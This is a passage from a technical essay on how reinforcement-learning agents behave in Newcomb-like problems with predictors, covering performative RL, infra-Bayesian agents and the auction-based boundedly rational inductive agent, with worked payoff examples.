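| Only the policy | One box in 95% of rounds | 9.5 | 10.5 | Two boxes |
| Only the policy | One box in 5% of rounds | 0.5 | 1.5 | Two boxes |

Bell and colleagues point out that if the environment predicts the agent's action with fixed accuracy, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, because the average payoff depends only on the action. They think predicting the policy is more realistic for AI systems. Someone who has a program's source code can work out the probabilities with which it chooses each action, but may not be able to foresee the random numbers it will draw.

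An early experiment used a forecast of the action. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, imagined a robot that has to decide whether to repair an underwater oil leak. If the forecast is "repair", repairing costs the robot 2,000 and not repairing costs it 1,000. If the forecast is "no repair", the costs are 4,000 and 3,000. Not repairing is therefore 1,000 cheaper whatever the forecast, just as taking both boxes always adds the contents of the transparent one. Their expected payoffs are

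$$\text{repair: } -2000a - 4000(1-a) \qquad \text{no repair: } -1000(1-a) - 3000a$$

so repairing is better when *a* is above 0.75. Meyer and colleagues sometimes describe *a* as the probability that the partner will cooperate. But if the partner's behaviour had nothing to do with the robot's own choice, not repairing would always be better and there would be no threshold. In their formulas, *a* is the probability that the forecast matches the robot's action.

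They tested a standard value-based method called SARSA and a simpler learner that averaged its payoffs, over 10,000 rounds and 50 runs. SARSA learned to repair when the accuracy was high and not to repair when it was close to zero. Around 0.75, it chose at random. The averaging learner came even closer to the calculated optimum. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with the same costs, the learners repaired if they received the sum of both robots' payoffs, but not if each received only its own. The experiment shows that ordinary learners can take the equivalent of one box if the forecast follows their actions. This is consistent with the theorem of Bell and colleagues, which makes one-boxing the ratifiable choice in a case like this.

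### Choosing the policy with the best worst case

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent based on infra-Bayesianism, the theory that Kosoy helped develop. The agent uses ordinary probabilities where it has grounds for them. Otherwise it keeps a set of possible environments without assigning probabilities to them. In outline, it works as follows:

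1. For each policy on a list of candidates, it calculates the expected payoff in every environment in the set.
2. It gives the policy the lowest of these values.
3. It follows the policy whose lowest value is highest.
4. After each observation, it updates the set. It also keeps a record of what it would have received if it had observed something else, so that its later choices stay consistent with its original plan.

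Suppose one slot machine pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, another pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process resets both probabilities every round. The agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees it at least 0.4 on average. It would do this even if it saw the first machine pay more often, because under these assumptions past results don't help predict the next round.

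In their test on Newcomb's problem, Aryal and colleagues used payoffs of 1 and 10 and a predictor that read the agent's policy. If the agent takes one box with probability *p*, the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability (2*a* − 1)*p* + 1 − *a*, where *a* is its accuracy. The policy therefore earns

$$11 - 10a + (20a - 11)\,p$$

Always one-boxing earns 10*a* and always two-boxing earns 11 − 10*a*, so one-boxing is better when *a* is above 0.55. Both payoffs are the same as when the predictor forecasts the action. But here, two-boxing still earns 1 more than one-boxing under any given policy, so a learner that compared actions would take both boxes even if the predictor were perfect. The infra-Bayesian agent compares policies. It chose the better one on both sides of 0.55, and its average payoff over 1,000 episodes was the highest possible. That maximum falls from 6 with a random predictor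 to 5.5 at the threshold, then rises to 10 with a perfect predictor. Aryal and colleagues report that the agent also found the best policies in Death in Damascus and the game with choices A and B.

Aryal and colleagues gave the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so, as they note, it had nothing to learn. Because the agent knew exactly which environment it was in, the worst case was the only case, and any agent with the same information that compared policies by their average payoff would have made the same choice. The test therefore supports Kosoy's claim that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves" Newcomb's problem only as a claim about choice. It doesn't show that an agent could discover by exploring how the predictor responds.

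In another test, the agent did have to learn. One of two machines gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and in "risky" worlds the machine that gave rewards more often could also cause a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent suffered this loss in 4% of runs, as did a greedy agent that gave risky worlds the correct probability of 99%. A greedy agent that wrongly gave them a probability of 1% suffered it in 65% of runs. Preparing for the worst case protected the infra-Bayesian agent from a bad prior, but made it much too cautious when only 1% of worlds were risky. Its median regret was then 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a greedy agent with the right probabilities.

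### Adjusting the policy directly

Policy-gradient methods don't need to choose the action with the highest estimate, so Bell and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover them. They directly adjust the policy's action probabilities in whatever direction seems to raise the total payoff. Van Roy (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods*, describes a simple one, REINFORCE, which makes actions more probable if they led to good results and less probable if they led to bad ones. He assumes each action's payoff distribution stays the same over time.

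If a predictor reads the policy, this assumption fails. In Newcomb's problem with payoffs of 1 and 10, the effect on total payoff of a small increase in *p* has two parts:

$$\frac{d}{dp}(1+9p) = \underbrace{10p-(10p+1)}_{\text{change of action: } -1} + \underbrace{10}_{\text{change of forecast}} = 9$$

REINFORCE estimates only the first part, since it compares the results of actions under the current policy. It therefore makes one-boxing less and less probable, although making it more probable would raise the total payoff. It ends up taking both boxes, like a value-based learner.

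Researchers have studied the same difficulty as "performative reinforcement learning", a term that Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic introduced in their 2022 paper *Performative Reinforcement Learning*. They call a policy performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment that it brings about, which closely matches ratifiability. A performatively optimal policy earns the most once the environment has responded to it. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is stable, but one-boxing is optimal. Mandal and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an agent converges to a stable policy if it repeatedly finds and adopts the best policy for its current environment. Such an agent that starts by one-boxing finds the box full, concludes that it should take both, and from then on finds the box empty.

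Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, derived the missing part for the general case. If θ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, the full gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \delta^t \Big(A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log P_{\pi_\theta}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t) + \nabla_\theta\, r_{\pi_\theta}(s_t,a_t)\Big)\right]$$

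where *A*ₜ is how much better the action was than the policy's average. The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The others measure how the next state and the payoff respond to a change of policy. In Newcomb's problem, the last term supplies the missing 10. To calculate it, the agent needs a model of how the predictor's forecast depends on the policy, and watching its own payoffs under one fixed policy can't provide that.

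In a simulated grid world, their method reached a total payoff of about 18 after 1,000 updates, while an earlier method that looks for stable policies stayed near 0. The experiment is better evidence than their convergence theorem, which allows an error as large as the highest total payoff any policy could earn.

An agent without such a model can try different policies. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) proposes a method that changes the current policy slightly in opposite directions, uses each version in the environment it produces, and compares the total payoffs. Suppose an agent takes one box with probability *p* = 0.5 and tries policies with *p* at 0.6 and 0.4. If the predictor knows about each change, the policies earn 6.4 and 4.6. Dividing the difference of 1.8 by the change of 0.2 gives the correct slope of 9, so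 the agent moves towards one-boxing.

The trial works only if the predictor responds to it. If the predictor still expects *p* to be 0.5, the two policies earn 5.4 and 5.6. The slope is −1, and the agent moves towards two-boxing, as it would after any unforeseen trial. The agent therefore has to follow each trial policy long enough for the prediction to adjust, and judge the policy by its total payoff. Comparing individual actions within a trial would again favour two-boxing.

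Chen and Huang prove that their method finds a policy that is approximately optimal for the payoff plus a bonus for random behaviour. They assume that the environment responds smoothly, that every policy visits every state often enough, and that the bonus is large enough to outweigh the environment's response. The number of policies the agent must evaluate grows roughly as the inverse fourth power of the permitted error, so halving the error requires evaluating about sixteen times as many. Bell and colleagues mention another approach, in which the agent learns to predict a policy's payoff from the policy itself. They think this avoids the problem in principle, but don't know how practical it is.

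Some predictors don't respond smoothly. Suppose Death always goes to the city that the agent is more likely to choose, and to Damascus if the probabilities are equal. No policy is ratifiable, because the agent could always do better by going to the city where Death isn't. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) considers agents that draw a whole policy at random before each episode, after which the environment responds to the policy drawn. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between two policies, one that goes to Damascus with probability 0.50 and one that goes there with probability 0.49. Death goes to Damascus in the first case and to Aleppo in the second. The agent earns 4.95 on average, and no fixed policy would earn more than 5 against the same behaviour by Death, so the mixture is almost stable.

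With several states, mixing policies is less effective. Mandal proves that a learning algorithm can always approach a weaker kind of stability, however abruptly the environment responds. This kind gives little weight to improvements in states that the current policy rarely visits. In one of his examples, a mixture is perfectly stable in the weaker sense, but for every mixture some other policy would do substantially better.

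An environment can also respond to the learning process itself. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one that simulates the agent to check whether it would have taken the same action if all its past rewards had been 0. If so, the agent gets +1, and otherwise −1. An agent that always takes the same action gets +1 every time, but a learner gets −1 whenever its past rewards change its action. Testing whole policies doesn't help, because the environment penalizes the agent for using the results.

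## Can an agent be rational without knowing what untaken actions would pay?

A value-based learner ends up two-boxing because it compares the two actions while holding the forecast fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues propose a standard of rationality that uses only the payoffs an agent actually receives, so it needs no such comparison. They call an agent that meets the standard a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA. In each round, the agent picks from a finite set of options, which may change between rounds, and receives a reward between 0 and 1.

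### An option that pays only when refused

The Simplified Adversarial Offer shows why payoffs for untaken options cause problems. The agent chooses between a sure option, which always pays 1/2, and a contrary option, which pays 1 if the agent's program picks the sure option in that round and 0 if it picks the contrary one.

Suppose an agent never randomizes, always takes the better option and knows everything relevant, including its own choice. If it knows it will take the sure option, the contrary one is worth 1, so it should take that instead. If it knows it will take the contrary option, that option is worth 0, so it should take the sure one. So no such agent can exist. But the problem looks easy if we consider only the rewards the agent can collect, because the contrary option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it.

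*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an earlier version in which a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box she predicted he would not take, and her prediction is right 75% of the time. Whichever box he buys contains money only a quarter of the time, so he loses 25 cents on average. A buyer who follows causal decision theory will still buy. The seller knows he can take at most one box, so at least one must contain $3. Before he chooses, he must therefore consider one of them at least 50% likely to contain the money, which makes it worth at least $1.50 to him. If he knows on Monday that he will face the offer on Tuesday, he will pay 20 cents to cancel it, although he could decline it for free.

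### Promises and records

In each round, a BRIA chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get, *e*ₜ. It considers a list of hypotheses, each of which outputs a recommended option and a promised reward *h*ₜ. "Take the sure option, expect 1/2" is a hypothesis, and so is any program that reads the available options and outputs such a pair.

The standard has two parts. First, the agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run:

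$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(e_t-r_t\right)\le 0$$

where *r*ₜ is the reward it received. Second, it needs a good reason to ignore any hypothesis that keeps promising more than it expects. The agent rejects a hypothesis in a round if *h*ₜ is greater than *e*ₜ. A test set *M* for the hypothesis is a set of rounds in which the agent took the recommended option. The hypothesis's record adds up how far the rewards in those rounds exceeded or fell short of its promises:

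$$\ell_T=\sum_{t\in M,\;t\le T}\left(r_t-h_t\right)$$

An agent covers a hypothesis if it rejects the hypothesis only finitely many times, or if the hypothesis's record, checked in the rounds when the agent rejects it, falls towards minus infinity. A bounded rational inductive agent (BRIA) never overestimates in the long run and covers every hypothesis on its list.

An agent can meet either requirement alone while choosing badly. It never overestimates if it always estimates 0, and it covers every hypothesis if it always estimates 1, since no hypothesis can promise more. To satisfy both, the agent has to match every promise that holds up under testing and then earn that much.

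In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the hypothesis "take the sure option, expect 1/2" always has a record of 0, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimate must therefore be at least 1/2 from some round on, and its long-run average reward must also be at least 1/2. Since the contrary option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, the agent must take the sure option in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Each test of the hypothesis "take the contrary option, expect 1" lowers that hypothesis's record by 1, so the agent may keep rejecting it as long as it keeps testing it.

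An agent needs promises because average rewards alone can mislead it about which hypothesis is better. Suppose each option is a number, and the reward for choosing it is that number. One hypothesis always picks the highest number. The other picks the lowest number above 1/2, or the highest number if none is above 1/2. If the agent tests the first when the options are 0.2 and 0.4, and the second when they are 0.6 and 0.9, the first averages 0.4 and the second 0.6. The worse hypothesis looks better because it was tested when the options were higher. With promises, the first hypothesis promises 0.4 in one kind of round and 0.9 in the other, and the reward always matches the promise. Testing at random would also remove the bias, but for any fixed testing schedule, some sequence of problems makes the comparison unfair.

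### Choosing by auction

Oesterheld and colleagues build a BRIA by letting the hypotheses bid for control of the agent. Each hypothesis has a wealth, which starts at 0. In each round:

1. Every hypothesis bids its promise, or its whole wealth if that is less.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and adopts the bid as its own estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
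4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance. In round *n*, hypothesis number *i* gets 1/(*n i*²).

Suppose an agent with only two hypotheses faces the Simplified Adversarial Offer. Hypothesis 1 is "take the contrary option, expect 1" and hypothesis 2 is "take the sure option, expect 1/2". For simplicity, the hypotheses receive each round's allowance at the start of that round.

| Round | Wealth of "contrary" | Wealth of "sure" | Winning bid | Reward | Winner's wealth afterwards |
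|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 (contrary) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 (contrary) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.458 | 0.458 (sure) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

From then on, "sure" always has enough allowance to cover its full promise of 1/2, and it gets the same amount back whenever it wins. "Contrary" wins only when its saved allowance exceeds 1/2, which happens in rounds 4, 7, 12 and 21. Each later test comes at a round number about 1.65 times that of the one before, so the agent makes fewer than 30 tests in a million rounds. The tests never end, but the share of reward the agent loses to them shrinks toward zero. The rule involves no randomness.

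The allowance explains how the agent meets both parts of the standard. Hypotheses can't spend more than they have, so their bids, which are also the agent's estimates, can't add up to more than the rewards plus the allowance. Even with infinitely many hypotheses, the total allowance over a million rounds is about 24, so the agent overestimates by at most 0.000024 a round on average. For coverage, the agent rejects a hypothesis only when that hypothesis has too little money to bid the full reward it promises. Each hypothesis receives an unlimited total allowance over time, so one that the agent rejects forever must have lost an unlimited amount in tests.

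The auction also prevents a wealthy hypothesis from keeping the agent on the $5 note indefinitely, as a wealthy trader did with the logical-inductor agent. That trader lost nothing because the market refunded all bets on the 10. Suppose the payoffs are scaled so that the 5 pays 1/2 and the 10 pays 1, and the hypothesis that favours the 5 starts with a wealth of 1,000. Once "take the 10, expect 1" has saved enough to bid 1, the wealthy hypothesis must bid at least 1 to keep control, and it gets only 1/2 back. It therefore loses at least 1/2 each round and runs out of money within about 2,000 rounds.

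Such an agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses do. If it used no more time than they do, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different action and promise a payoff of 1. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis without ever testing it.

### The dispute over regret

Theorists usually judge a bandit algorithm by whether its average regret per round tends to zero. No deterministic agent can achieve this in the Simplified Adversarial Offer. An agent that always takes the sure option has a regret of 1/2 per round, because the other option would have paid 1 every time with the payoffs held fixed. Alternating between the options halves its regret to 1/4 but also halves its reward.

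An agent can reach zero regret if it randomizes and the environment can't predict the draw. Suppose the environment runs a separate copy of the agent's program, which makes its own random choices. The sure option pays 1/2, and if the agent takes it with probability *p*, the contrary option pays *p* on average. At *p* = 1/2, both options pay the same and the agent has no regret, though it earns no more than it would by always taking the sure option. At *p* = 3/4, it would earn 0.5625 but have a regret of about 0.19.

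Oesterheld and colleagues give a variant of Newcomb's problem in which regret is an even worse guide. If the agent takes one box with probability *p*, one-boxing pays 1/4 + *p*/2 on average, and two-boxing pays *p*/4 more than that. The agent's expected reward and regret are then

$$\text{reward}=\frac14+\frac p2+\frac{(1-p)\,p}{4}\qquad\qquad \text{regret}=\frac{p^2}{4}$$

Both increase with *p*, so the agent minimizes its regret by always two-boxing. This earns 1/4, whereas always one-boxing would earn 3/4. The example won't persuade causal decision theorists, because they already favour two-boxing.

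Learning theorists have made a similar complaint. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that if an opponent reacts to past moves, regret compares the player's results with what different moves would have earned had the opponent still reacted to the original ones. A player could then keep its regret low by repeating an action after which every option does badly. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise argues that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against such an opponent.

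Arora and colleagues keep the idea of regret but change the comparison. Their "policy regret" is the difference between what the player got and what it would have got by playing one fixed action from the start, with the opponent reacting to that action. They prove that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent, since an opponent might punish the player forever for its first move. But if the opponent remembers only a limited number of moves, the player can repeat each action for longer than that and learn from its average payoff. Suppose a predictor in Newcomb's problem, with boxes worth 1 and 10, forecasts that the agent will repeat its last choice. In blocks of ten rounds, one-boxing averages at least 9 and two-boxing at most 2, so the agent can learn to one-box. Learning this way is slower. In an ordinary bandit problem with a fixed set of actions, the guaranteed limit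 on regret over *T* rounds rises from roughly √*T* to *T* to the power 2/3.

There is still a good case for ordinary regret when the environment doesn't react to the agent. Regret then measures how much more the best fixed choice would have earned. The best algorithms also limit regret after any given number of rounds, while the BRIA standard sets no such limit. Oesterheld and colleagues also concede that artificial agents can almost always randomize in ways an adversary can't foresee.

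They object to requiring randomness partly on philosophical grounds, because they want a theory of choice to assume as little as possible about the problem. An environment can also penalize randomizing. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a seller who can't predict how a coin will land but empties both boxes on seeing the buyer toss it. A BRIA may randomize but doesn't have to.

### What a BRIA learns

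Several theorems describe what any BRIA achieves in the long run, provided its list includes every hypothesis that a program can compute within some time limit.

Suppose that in each round the agent can easily identify an option guaranteed to pay at least a known amount. A BRIA's average reward is then at least the average of those amounts. The proof is the same as for the sure option, because a hypothesis that promises the guaranteed amount never overestimates the reward. This result also protects the agent from the seller with two boxes. The agent can always avoid a loss by buying nothing, so a BRIA that faced the offer repeatedly would stop losing money on average.

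If an option's payoffs vary independently around an average that a program can compute, a BRIA eventually earns at least that average. In the running example, with payoffs rescaled between 0 and 1, the safe action's payoff is 0.5 and a good risky action's payoff averages 0.8. The hypothesis "take the risky action, expect 0.79" gains about 0.01 per test on average, so its record can't fall without limit and the agent can't reject it forever. A BRIA therefore can't get permanently stuck on the safe action, as the greedy agent can. The agent doesn't need to know the 0.8 in advance, because its list contains a hypothesis for every such number.

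The result extends to payoffs that are deterministic but look random to the agent. Suppose one option pays the value of a remote binary digit of π, and the other pays a sure 0.6. If no sufficiently fast program can predict these digits, a BRIA learns to take the 0.6. If the sure payoff were 0.4 instead, it would learn to bet on the digit.

In a two-player game, a player's security level is the most she can guarantee herself with a fixed action, whatever the other player does. Each BRIA earns at least its security level in the long run. For any outcome that gives both players more than their security levels, some pair of BRIAs comes arbitrarily close to it. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, the security level is 1, so two BRIAs can settle on cooperation. They cooperate in most rounds and test the hypothesis "defect, expect 5" only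 when the other player also defects, so the test yields 1 and the hypothesis fails.

Oesterheld said on AXRP in 2023 that he wanted a theory of learning in which cooperating with a copy of oneself counts as rational, since algorithms that minimize regret have to learn not to cooperate. Under the theorem, two BRIAs can settle on cooperation, but other pairs settle on outcomes barely better than mutual defection. But every BRIA learns to cooperate with an exact copy that always makes the same choice, because cooperating then guarantees a payoff of 3.

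The same reasoning leads to one-boxing. Suppose the boxes contain 1 and 10, the predictor is perfect, and we divide the payoffs by 11 to keep them between 0 and 1. One-boxing always pays 10/11, so a BRIA must average at least 10/11. If it took both boxes in a share *s* of rounds, it would average (10 − 9*s*)/11, so *s* must tend to zero. The agent reaches the evidential theorist's answer without calculating conditional probabilities.

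This derivation requires the predictor to foresee the agent's tests as well as its usual choices. If the predictor misses the tests, the hypothesis "take both, expect 1" yields its promised reward when tested, so a BRIA, like a value-based learner, can't keep one-boxing. An agent that usually takes both boxes would then get 0 from each test of one-boxing, and may continue to two-box. The auction has an advantage over random trials here because a predictor that can run the agent's whole program can also foresee when the agent will test a hypothesis.

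### A BRIA at the bridge

In *Musings on Exploration*, a troll punishes exploration: staying pays 0.5, crossing pays 1, and crossing as an experiment pays 0. Oesterheld and colleagues don't discuss this case, but their definitions imply that a BRIA may keep refusing to cross except when testing. If the agent usually stays, the hypothesis "cross, expect 1" predicts more than the agent earns, so the agent has to test it infinitely often. If the troll treats every test as an experiment, each one pays 0. After *k* tests the hypothesis has earned *k* less than it predicted, so the agent may keep rejecting it.

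But an agent that crosses in every round is also a BRIA. It expects 1 and gets 1, so it doesn't overestimate, and no hypothesis can promise more than 1, so the agent has nothing to test. Both agents meet the standard, although one earns twice as much as the other.

The order of the hypotheses alone determines which of the two agents the auction produces. Suppose the troll counts a crossing as an experiment if the winning hypothesis has too little wealth to bid the full amount it promises.

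- If "cross, expect 1" is number 1 and "stay, expect 0.5" is number 2, "cross" starts round 1 with a wealth of 1 and bids its full promise. The troll lets the agent cross, the hypothesis gets its 1 back, and the agent crosses forever.
- If the order is reversed, "stay" wins at first, and "cross" must save up from a smaller allowance. It first outbids "stay" in round 4, with only 0.52. The troll blows up the bridge, and the hypothesis has to start saving again. It wins in rounds 33 and 248, and about seven times as late each time after that, but it never has more than 0.52 to bid, so every crossing fails.

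The refusal depends on the initial order of the agent's hypotheses, just as the averaging agents' choices depended on their starting estimates of 0.4 and 0.6. By Demski's first test in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, this dependence means the refusal doesn't reveal a deep flaw.

The agent that refuses to cross receives the same rewards as an agent in the Simplified Adversarial Offer, 1/2 for one option and 0 for the other. The contrary option can never reward an agent that takes it, whereas crossing the bridge with full confidence would give a reward of 1. A standard that uses only the rewards an agent received can't distinguish the two cases. Relying on received rewards makes the Simplified Adversarial Offer easy, but it also lets the agent keep refusing to cross the bridge.

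### The long run and the current round

The guarantees don't constrain the agent's choice in any particular round. An agent could choose absurdly for the first billion rounds, follow the auction from then on, and still be a BRIA. The auction can also be extremely slow to try a hypothesis that comes late in the list. With an allowance of 1/(*n i*²), hypothesis number 10 needs about 10^43 rounds to save up a wealth of 1, if it wins no auctions in the meantime. A larger allowance of 1/(√*n i*²) also meets the theory's conditions and cuts the wait to about 2,500 rounds, but it raises the limit on the agent's average overestimate over a million rounds from 0.000024 to about 0.003.

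A BRIA also aims only at the current round's reward. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5 and another gives 0.6, but taking the second even once lowers every later reward to 0.1. An agent that always avoided the second option would earn 0.5 a round, less than the 0.6 predicted by the hypothesis "take the second option, expect 0.6". To reject that hypothesis, the agent would have to test it, which means taking the second option, or overestimate its own rewards, which the standard rules out. Every BRIA with this hypothesis on its list therefore takes the second option at some point. Once in this trap, it can still meet the standard perfectly, as an asymptotically optimal agent can.

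Letting hypotheses bid for plans that last several rounds would help, but it raises a problem. Suppose a plan ends with a reward of 0.9 or 0.3, depending on a fair coin tossed halfway through, so it is worth 0.6 at the start. If a rival can buy the plan for slightly more than 0.6 after the toss, it will do so only when the reward will be 0.9. The original bidder then gets about 0.6 half the time and 0.3 otherwise, or 0.45 on average. It would lose on average by bidding the plan's true value, so the agent may choose a worse plan.
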